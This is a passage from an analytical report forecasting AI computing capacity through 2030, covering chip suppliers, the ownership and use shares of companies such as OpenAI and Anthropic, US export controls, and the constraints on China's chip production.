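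If annual additions to world capacity grow by 30 per cent a year from 31 GW in 2026, they will total about 93 GW over 2027 and 2028. Broadcom's 30 GW would be about a third of that, before counting Trainium or the TPUs from MediaTek. Broadcom may not count gigawatts in quite the same way, but custom chips would probably account for at least a third of the power capacity added in those years.

### How much of the 2030 stock is still undecided?

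Most of the accelerators that exist at the end of 2030 will have been made in 2028 or later, even if growth slows sharply. For three of the earlier cases, the next table compares what happens if Nvidia supplies 35 or 70 per cent of the computing capacity added from 2028 to 2030. It assumes that Nvidia accounts for 60 per cent of the stock at the end of 2027.

| Case | Share of 2030 stock made in 2028–2030 | Nvidia's share in 2030 if it supplies 35% of additions | If it supplies 70% |
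|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, extended with slower growth | 90% | 37% | 69% |
| Flat spending from 2027 | 70% | 43% | 67% |
| Spending halves in 2027 and stays there | 60% | 45% | 66% |

Nvidia's present lead therefore has little effect on its share in 2030. In the slower extension of Dean's model, reducing its share at the end of 2027 from 60 to 50 per cent would lower its 2030 share by only one percentage point. Nvidia would keep more of its lead in a downturn, because fewer new chips would be added and the existing stock would make up more of the total.

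Announced contracts determine only part of the later supply. Broadcom's outlook ends with its 2028 financial year, and in Dean's slower case, chips added in 2029 and 2030 make up about three-quarters of the 2030 stock. If designers continue to fix their orders about a year before delivery, as Google did for its 2026 TPUs, they could still be competing for much of that capacity in 2029.

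## Which companies will own and use the capacity?

The companies that own most of the world's accelerators are largely different from those that build the best-known models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity, so forecasts need to estimate owners' and users' shares separately. A few developers could use a growing share of the total while ownership spreads across more companies.

### Shares at the end of 2025

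Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Google had the most, about 5 million H100e, thanks to its TPUs. Epoch estimates that Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million.

In September, Epoch AI published its latest estimates of use. The last column below shows them as shares of the 16 million H100e that were operating, assuming chips start work one quarter after sale.

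| Developer | Used in December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share of operating capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 18 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, within the 15–20 per cent that Epoch AI had estimated in May. If chips take two quarters to come into use, the two companies' share was 24 per cent.

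The estimate of Anthropic's capacity is less reliable than OpenAI's. OpenAI disclosed its own power capacity, but the estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the memo may be biased. The memo's figure is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. Two Amazon sites alone probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, so a total above 1 million is plausible.

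Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch counts this capacity for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI. Including it could raise OpenAI's figure by up to 25 per cent.

Most of the evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's AI computing capacity is rising comes from 2025, when OpenAI's capacity grew 4.5-fold and Anthropic's 5.7-fold while the world's tripled. In 2024, OpenAI's capacity grew about 3.7-fold, no faster than the world's.

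### What Dean expected for 2027

In April 2025, Dean forecast each large owner's share of the world's capacity at the end of 2027. The table compares those shares with Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025.

| Owner | End of 2025 (Epoch AI) | End of 2027 (Dean) | Dean's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 17% | 18% | Demand from OpenAI |
| Google | 25% | 18% | It already has a large stock, so it expands more slowly |
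| Amazon | 12% | 18% | Demand from Anthropic and its own AI work |
| Meta | 11% | 9% | Weak revenue from its mostly open models |
| xAI | 3% | 9% | Elon Musk's backing and about $100bn of hardware spending |

Dean expected OpenAI to use 20 per cent of the world's capacity by then, up from 5 per cent at the end of 2024, because its revenue would pay for rapid expansion. Dean assumed for illustration that OpenAI would be the leading user. Anthropic would use 11 per cent and xAI 12 per cent. Google and Meta would devote 80 to 90 per cent of their accelerators to advanced AI, up from about 30 per cent, giving Google's AI laboratory 16 per cent of the world total and Meta's 6 per cent.

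The forecast for xAI has been the least accurate. Dean assumed that xAI would use all the capacity it owned, which is hard to reconcile with its using 12 per cent and owning 9. Instead, xAI is renting Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes.

That price helps explain why xAI would rent out its hardware. If the $15 billion a year covered only Colossus 1's 300,000 H100e, Anthropic would be paying $5.70 an hour for each. If it also got an equal amount of capacity from Colossus 2, it would be paying about $2.85, still above the $2.40 that Patel reported as a high rent for an H100 in March.

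SpaceX may still become one of the largest owners, as Dean predicted for xAI. Its agreements with Anthropic will bring in about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A gigawatt usually rents for $10–15 billion a year, so this would pay for 2.5 to 3.7 GW, or less if Anthropic is again paying a premium.

Google's share had risen to about 25 per cent by the end of 2025, from the 21 per cent Dean estimated a year earlier. Its share would have to fall quickly to reach 18 per cent by the end of 2027. This could happen if more of its TPUs go to outside buyers.

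### Is Anthropic becoming an owner?

Dean also expected a leading AI company to start building its own data centres in late 2026, once its annual revenue reached about $50 billion, and to own 6 per cent of the world's capacity a year later. Dean predicted the timing well. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus described a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which the company began signing purchase and lease agreements around the end of September. Anthropic wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it and could put their own needs first.

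Direct gives Anthropic more control, but Anthropic will not own most of the hardware. Partners will obtain the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion over five-year leases. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). It has since bought $3.4 billion of power equipment (Hong, 2026, *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*).

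Future ownership shares will therefore depend partly on how analysts classify these leases. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented cloud capacity to the cloud company, but it may assign hardware held jointly with outside investors to the AI company that controls it. If Epoch applied the second rule to the TPUs that Anthropic leases from Broadcom's financing company, Anthropic's share could jump, even though it would not legally own them.

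The same contracts may reduce the hyperscalers' 71 per cent share. *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) lists the commitments in a draft of the prospectus. Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $252 billion, Broadcom's TPUs for more than $160 billion, and the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda for up to $86 billion. About half of this money would go to suppliers other than the hyperscalers, before counting SpaceX.

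### How much room is left to grow?

A developer can expand faster than the industry only by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI illustrates the limit with a simple calculation:

share after t years = starting share × (developers' growth factor ÷ world's growth factor)^t

If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's capacity and quadruple theirs every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 84 per cent after five. The next table shows how the result changes with the two growth rates.

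| Developers' growth a year | World's growth a year | Years for share to double | Years until they use everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 times | 2.5 times | 3.8 | 8.8 |

The world's capacity is unlikely to triple every year until 2030, so the room for companies to grow faster than the world total could run out sooner than in Epoch's example. In the slower extension of Dean's model, the world has just under 200 million H100e at the end of 2028. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their combined 2.9 million H100e every year from the end of 2025, they would have about 188 million by then and would need more than the entire world stock early in 2029.

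After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. To keep quadrupling their capacity every year, they would need the world's annual additions to quadruple too. Even if computing capacity per dollar kept improving at its usual rate, capex would have to triple every year, whereas hyperscalers' capex has been growing by about 70 per cent a year.

Other customers have reserved much of the remaining capacity under long contracts, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have to buy them out or wait. Still, as long as other users hold most of the world's capacity, the two companies can grow quickly without any increase in chip production. Their recent growth is therefore a poor guide to how fast the world total can grow.

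### Will two companies use most of it by 2028?

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel estimated that the two companies are taking about 30 per cent of the capacity added in 2026 and will take 40 to 50 per cent in 2027. He expects the world to add about 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI can outbid other users because they earn more from each megawatt. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from a megawatt that rents for $10–15 million.

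The two companies can use more than half of the world's capacity only if they take more than half of the additions in at least one year. On Patel's figures, and if computing per watt improves by 27 per cent a year, they would need more than 60 per cent of the capacity added in 2028 to use half of the world total at the end of that year.

The companies' reported plans are much smaller. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, and uses 12 GW as an example. Anthropic plans to have 5 GW at the end of 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028, according to *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026). The world column below starts from 20 GW at the end of 2025 and adds Patel's figures. The chips sold by then need roughly 20 GW if they are as efficient as OpenAI's. All the figures are probably for IT power.

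| End of year | OpenAI (GW) | Anthropic (GW) | World (GW) | Share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 20 | 16% |
| 2026 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 20% |
| 2027 | 12 | 9.5 | 100 | 21% |

These plans imply that OpenAI and Anthropic will take 23 per cent of the capacity added in 2027, about half the share Patel expects. They also put OpenAI well below the 20 per cent in Dean's figures and Anthropic close to the 11 per cent.

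The plans could be out of date. In an investor memo reported in Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI predicted that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW at the end of this year and 7 to 8 GW at the end of next. Patel now expects both Anthropic and OpenAI to end this year above 5 GW. He also says his 2027 estimate reflects signed contracts, which may exceed older internal forecasts.

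Anthropic's disclosed commitments do not support the higher figure, however. In November it reported $900.9 billion of obligations and said it expects to incur $451.6 billion of that before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, the $451.6 billion would pay for an average of 7 to 11 GW over the period. If Anthropic followed the reported path to 15 GW and stayed there, it would need an average of about 12 GW. It must therefore sign more contracts to carry out its present plans, and many more to match Patel's projection.

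### Company targets for 2030

OpenAI has the clearest target for 2030, which is 30 GW of capacity. It released a graphic showing this target in April, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026). The target is almost 16 times the 1.9 GW OpenAI had in 2025, as Mujtaba noted in *OpenAI To Scale-Up AI Compute Capacity To A Whopping 30GW By 2030*.

The same month, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. However, its Stargate programme had only 0.3 GW running at the time.

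Anthropic's reported path stops at over 15 GW in 2028. Adding that to OpenAI's 30 GW gives 45 GW of IT power, or about 54 to 63 GW of facility power. This is a minimum for 2030, because Anthropic would presumably keep growing for two more years. It equals:

- about half of the 110 GW implied by the IEA's central forecast
- 26 to 30 per cent of Gartner's 210 GW
- 18 to 21 per cent of Europe 2031's 300 GW

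The same targets would make the two companies dominant in the IEA's forecast but leave their share close to its present level in the Europe 2031 forecast. OpenAI's target alone would be 12 to 14 per cent of 300 GW, slightly more than the 11 per cent of computing capacity it used at the end of 2025. If the supply-based totals are right, the two companies would have to far exceed their published plans to use most of the world's capacity.

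Adding developers' targets to those of cloud companies would count some capacity twice. A gigawatt that Oracle builds for OpenAI would appear in both companies' plans, and one that SpaceX rents to Anthropic could appear in the plans of both.

### What could spread capacity more widely?

OpenAI and Anthropic would need 70 to 80 per cent of the capacity added in 2028 to reach a combined 100 GW that year. Patel doubts that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell them enough to reach that share. Google planned to give its cloud business just over half of its AI computing capacity in 2026 and keep the rest for its own products and research.

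Smaller companies can also compete for hardware by running open models. According to Patel, someone can rent a rack of Nvidia chips, download the Kimi model and earn more than the rack costs. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25–50 million a year per megawatt to outbid enough of these users. They can afford this only if customers keep paying far more for their models than for open ones.

That advantage shrinks when a developer holds back its best model, as Patel says both companies have done for safety reasons. Rivals then have time to catch up, and revenue per megawatt stops growing. New regulation could have the same effect if it delayed the leading developers' models more than open ones.

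Falling demand would also free capacity. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but many of its computing bills are fixed (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). In a slump, Anthropic would therefore have good reason to use the capacity itself or rent it to others.

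Other agreements are easier to end. Either side can cancel the SpaceX deals with 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for the first and March for the second. A further $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are conditional or terminable, some because a supplier still has to arrange financing, facilities or approvals. This capacity could go to other users well before 2030, even if the owners build it all.

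## How might national shares change under different export controls?

A country's share of AI computing capacity can mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own or the chips they use. For example, a server in Malaysia may belong to an American cloud company and run models for a Chinese customer. US export controls have mostly restricted where chips go and who buys them, so Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not import.

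### Where the chips are now

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. Pilz and colleagues, who listed individual AI supercomputers instead of tracing shipments, put the shares in early 2025 at 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China.

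Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total computing capacity, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. If the highest estimate is right, smuggled chips made up most of China's total.

Trade records support only part of the median estimate. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the $39,000 per H100e that Microsoft paid in 2024, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 80,000 H100e, an eighth of the median.

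China's share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031, using Epoch's data on chip owners, puts it at 11.5 per cent in gigawatts but only about 5 per cent in H100e, so hardware elsewhere must do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt as China's. The 5 per cent is half the share in the customs data. Smuggled chips may explain much of the difference, since ownership data could easily miss them.

### What US law now allows

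China's access to foreign chips depends on several US rules, three of them from this year. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China. The change does not cover Nvidia's Blackwell or Rubin chips. These sales also carry a 25 per cent tariff and require third-party testing, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

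An exporter must also show that the computing power it ships to China will not exceed half of what it ships to US customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. This cap would be very loose if it covered all AI chips together. If 72 per cent of this year's 33 million H100e go to the United States, the cap would allow shipments of about 12 million to China, six times its total stock at the end of 2025. It would be much tighter if officials applied it to each chip model separately, since US buyers now mostly want newer chips than the H200.

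In May the Bureau confirmed that the licence requirement also applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence just as its parent does. Chinese companies could still get around the rule by renting computing capacity in someone else's data centre.

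The remote-access rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close that route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than 1 per cent of a large modern site. The rule counts linked data centres as one.

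Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer or user has a US parent. It formally cancels most of the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The government is accepting comments until January 19, so details may change.

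Congress may make the remote-access controls more durable. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, and a statute would be harder for a later administration to withdraw than an interim rule.

US permission does not guarantee Chinese purchases. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

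### Projected shares in 2031

Europe 2031's forecast assumes no major change of policy. The last column applies its shares to its projected world total of about 370 GW.

| Region | Share in 2031 | Approximate capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | slightly under 70% | 255 |
| China | 15% | 56 |
| Europe | slightly over 5% | 21 |
| Elsewhere | 11% | 41 |

China's increase from 11.5 to 15 per cent is in its share of power capacity, measured in gigawatts. If the efficiency gap stays at 2.5 times, 15 per cent of the power provides about 7 per cent of the computing. If the gap doubles, as it might if Chinese chips fall further behind, the same power provides only 3.5 per cent, so China could lose share in computing capacity even as its share of power grows.

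The European figure comes from a count of existing and announced AI sites of at least 10 MW. Their combined capacity reaches about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW in 2031. France has 37 per cent of that capacity, and Norway and Germany have 9 per cent each. Europe's share rises to 8 per cent in 2028, then falls because other regions grow faster. The count assumes that developers will complete most announced projects, which is optimistic given how many American proposals have no tenant or power connection. If they completed only half, Europe would have less than 3 per cent of the total.

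In an alternative case, Europe adopts a much more ambitious policy and reaches 15 per cent of world capacity, or about 56 GW. Most of the extra 35 GW would arrive in 2030 and 2031, so Europe would need about a quarter of the world's additions in those two years. Europe 2031 projects that the United States' share would fall by about 9 percentage points as a result, and China's by 1.5. The world total would stay the same because chip factories would already be running at nearly full capacity.

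Plans elsewhere are larger but riskier. Sites of at least 1 GW announced in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil total almost 24 GW. Even if developers built all of them, other projects would have to supply 17 GW to reach the forecast 41 GW. The UAE's plan is for 5 GW, compared with roughly 3 GW planned for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. India's plans also total 5 GW, including one 3 GW project.

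The Gulf projects also depend on foreign policy. The November rule restored licence requirements for countries including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, whose announced sites total 8.5 GW. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the global expansion of AI computing but could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. If American companies own or rent the finished sites, much of their capacity will still count as American when national shares are measured by ownership or use.

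### What limits China's own chips?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia. Epoch thinks Huawei makes about 80 per cent of China's AI computing capacity, so the national total would be about 1.1 million H100e.

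The immediate shortage is of HBM. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks before US controls on it took effect, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out this year. The next table shows how much of Huawei's output depends on each kind of memory.

| Chip and memory source, 2026 | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, with slower non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C, with stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
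| Ascend 950DT, with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, with smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chinese HBM therefore supports only about a seventh of this year's output. China's main memory maker, CXMT, could go from starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch uses. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would still make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Even if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, which Epoch considers implausible, it would reach only 11 per cent.

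Poor yields are the second limit. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. On that assumption, about 18 per cent of the dies made for Huawei's 910C would work, compared with 35 per cent of the smaller dies made for the 950. The smaller die would double the usable silicon from each wafer, but it also makes the chip slower. The 950 has about half the speed of an H100, while the 910C has about three-quarters.

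CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Huawei's Ascend 910B has fewer active cores than the earlier 910, probably because of poor yields or limited capacity at the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, faces low yields and scarce HBM as it tries to deliver 500,000 accelerators this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

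Without EUV machines, SMIC is limited to processes comparable to 5 and 7 nm. It can print finer patterns by exposing each layer several times with older DUV machines, but this slows production and adds errors. SMIC's best process in volume production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch expects that gap to last until 2030. The gap will matter more as memory becomes easier to get, because by then Nvidia will pair each gigabyte with much more computing power.

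The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion from more generous assumptions. Even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the total computing power it produced would fall from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, provides a check on these estimates. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated 286 MW of IT power for four buildings by counting the cooling units visible in satellite images and estimating how much heat they could remove. They left out one zone of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for dense AI servers. Motion blur on the cooling fans helped show which buildings were running.

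The three working buildings at Horinger hold about 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This estimate is based on which Ascend chips Huawei had probably installed, assuming four months between sale and use. Horinger is probably among the largest AI sites in China, but these buildings have 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

The gap between US and Chinese computing capacity will probably widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should have about 26 times as many. Horinger now uses 170 MW of IT power and cost about $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e. By comparison, the total 2025 capex of the nine cloud companies TrendForce tracks was about $35,000 per H100e added worldwide.

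The Horinger site shows that Huawei's hardware uses power inefficiently in practice as well as in its specifications. A gigawatt of facility power there supports 340,000 to 400,000 H100e, compared with about 1.05 million for Nvidia's B200. Horinger had used only about 11 per cent of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold, so it cannot establish China's national total.

### Three export regimes compared

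The table below gives rough estimates for 2028, the last year of Epoch's detailed Huawei forecast. It compares China with world additions of about 101 million H100e, a figure from the slower extension of Dean's model. The estimates assume that US controls on chipmaking tools stay in place, except in the open-sales scenario.

| US policy | Imports (million H100e) | Domestic output (million H100e) | New capacity rented abroad (million H100e) | Share of world additions |
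|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits on chips, tools and remote access | 0.1–0.5, all smuggled | 1.5 | close to 0 | about 2% |
| Licensed sales of older chips | 1–2.5 | 1.5 | 0–3 | 2.5–7% |
| Open sales | 9–17, including rentals | 1.5 | included in imports | 10–18% |

The domestic figure starts from Huawei's 1 million H100e. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 65 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2028, so other Chinese designers might add about 500,000 H100e. Looser controls on chipmaking tools would raise the total, but new factories would add little by 2028.

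For licensed sales, the table assumes that China imports a million chips a year. That adds 1 million H100e a year if the chips are H200s, or 2.5 million if the US government allows sales of the B200 once it is two generations old. The upper figure for rentals assumes that countries outside the United States, China and Europe receive 11 per cent of world additions and that Chinese companies may rent a quarter of that. Renting chips remotely could therefore matter as much as importing them, though customs records can't be used to measure it.

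With open sales, Chinese and American companies would get similar hardware for each dollar, so their shares would roughly follow their spending. US companies were investing four to five times as much as Chinese ones, according to a comment by an AI 2027 contributor on the post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*. China plans to invest $532 billion in computing over five years, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). That averages about $106 billion a year, about a seventh of what the four largest US spenders plan for 2026. These ratios give the range of 10 to 18 per cent for China's share.

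China's own policy could hold imports far below these levels. Hart reports that Chinese buyers avoid US chips even where licences exist, and the H200s in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing is willing to leave hardware unused to protect Chinese chipmakers. The strict regime is closest to where US policy is now heading. According to Parekh, Washington and the American AI laboratories acted in November against smuggled chips, rented chips and Chinese developers' use of American models' outputs.

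While memory is scarce, sales to China also reduce the computing capacity available to other countries. An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which would support about 1.8 H100e if used in B200s instead. Each H200 made for China would therefore add one H100e there and remove almost two elsewhere. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China by early March, then moved capacity to Rubin while it waited for Beijing's approval, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

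### Do controls slow China or speed up its industry?

Critics of the controls argue that they give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia chips have to adapt their software to Huawei's chips and help find and fix the faults. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones, which could eventually move the centre of AI development towards China. Huawei is also building its own factories. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* expects them to increase Chinese production significantly and help the company improve its manufacturing.

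Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that China is unlikely to overtake the West in the next few years, because controls on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of large-scale production and Chinese chips still have unstable, poorly documented software. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

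The two arguments are partly about different controls. Limits on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while limits on HBM and lithography machines restrict how many it can make. Huawei currently seems to lack the memory to meet existing demand, so more customers would add little to its output before 2028. Those customers could still help improve its software, and they would make it safer for Chinese firms to invest in HBM and packaging. Allowing Nvidia chip sales while keeping the equipment controls would probably raise China's computing capacity in the short term, but the effect on its chip industry in the 2030s is uncertain.

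### Could China catch up by 2030?

The case that China could narrow the gap with the US rests mainly on electricity, manufacturing growth and large systems. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe how China's rapid expansion of power supply could help. To make up for the weakness of each Ascend chip, Huawei plans to connect 8,192 of them in one system, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's usual rack. Huawei's chips also seem to compare better on memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model can answer. On that measure, Huawei's domestically supplied output would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028 instead of 1 per cent.

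In Epoch's optimistic case, Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 per cent of them for HBM, 18 times the 2026 level. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year. If other Chinese designers added another 50 per cent, the national total would be 18 to 27 million. That would be 6 to 9 per cent of world additions in the slower extension of Dean's model, or 19 to 29 per cent if world spending stays flat after 2026. A slump elsewhere could therefore raise China's share more than faster progress at home, provided China kept spending.

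China's official plans seem more modest. Hart gives the 2030 target as 9,800 exaflops, which equals about 10 million H100e at 16-bit precision, the usual basis for Chinese figures. That would be less than 2 per cent of the 620 million H100e in Dean's slower extension, though the target may not cover every private data centre.

Cheap, plentiful electricity will help China much more once it has enough chips. At Horinger's efficiency, 18 to 27 million H100e would need about 38 to 56 GW of new IT power in one year. The same AI 2027 contributor expected China to remain well behind through 2027, but gave it "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030 if it learns to build EUV machines and power shortages slow American construction. Huawei plans to stack processor dies, which could partly make up for the lack of EUV, but its AI chips will not use this method until 2030. Nvidia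 expects to ship stacked dies made on a much denser process in 2028.
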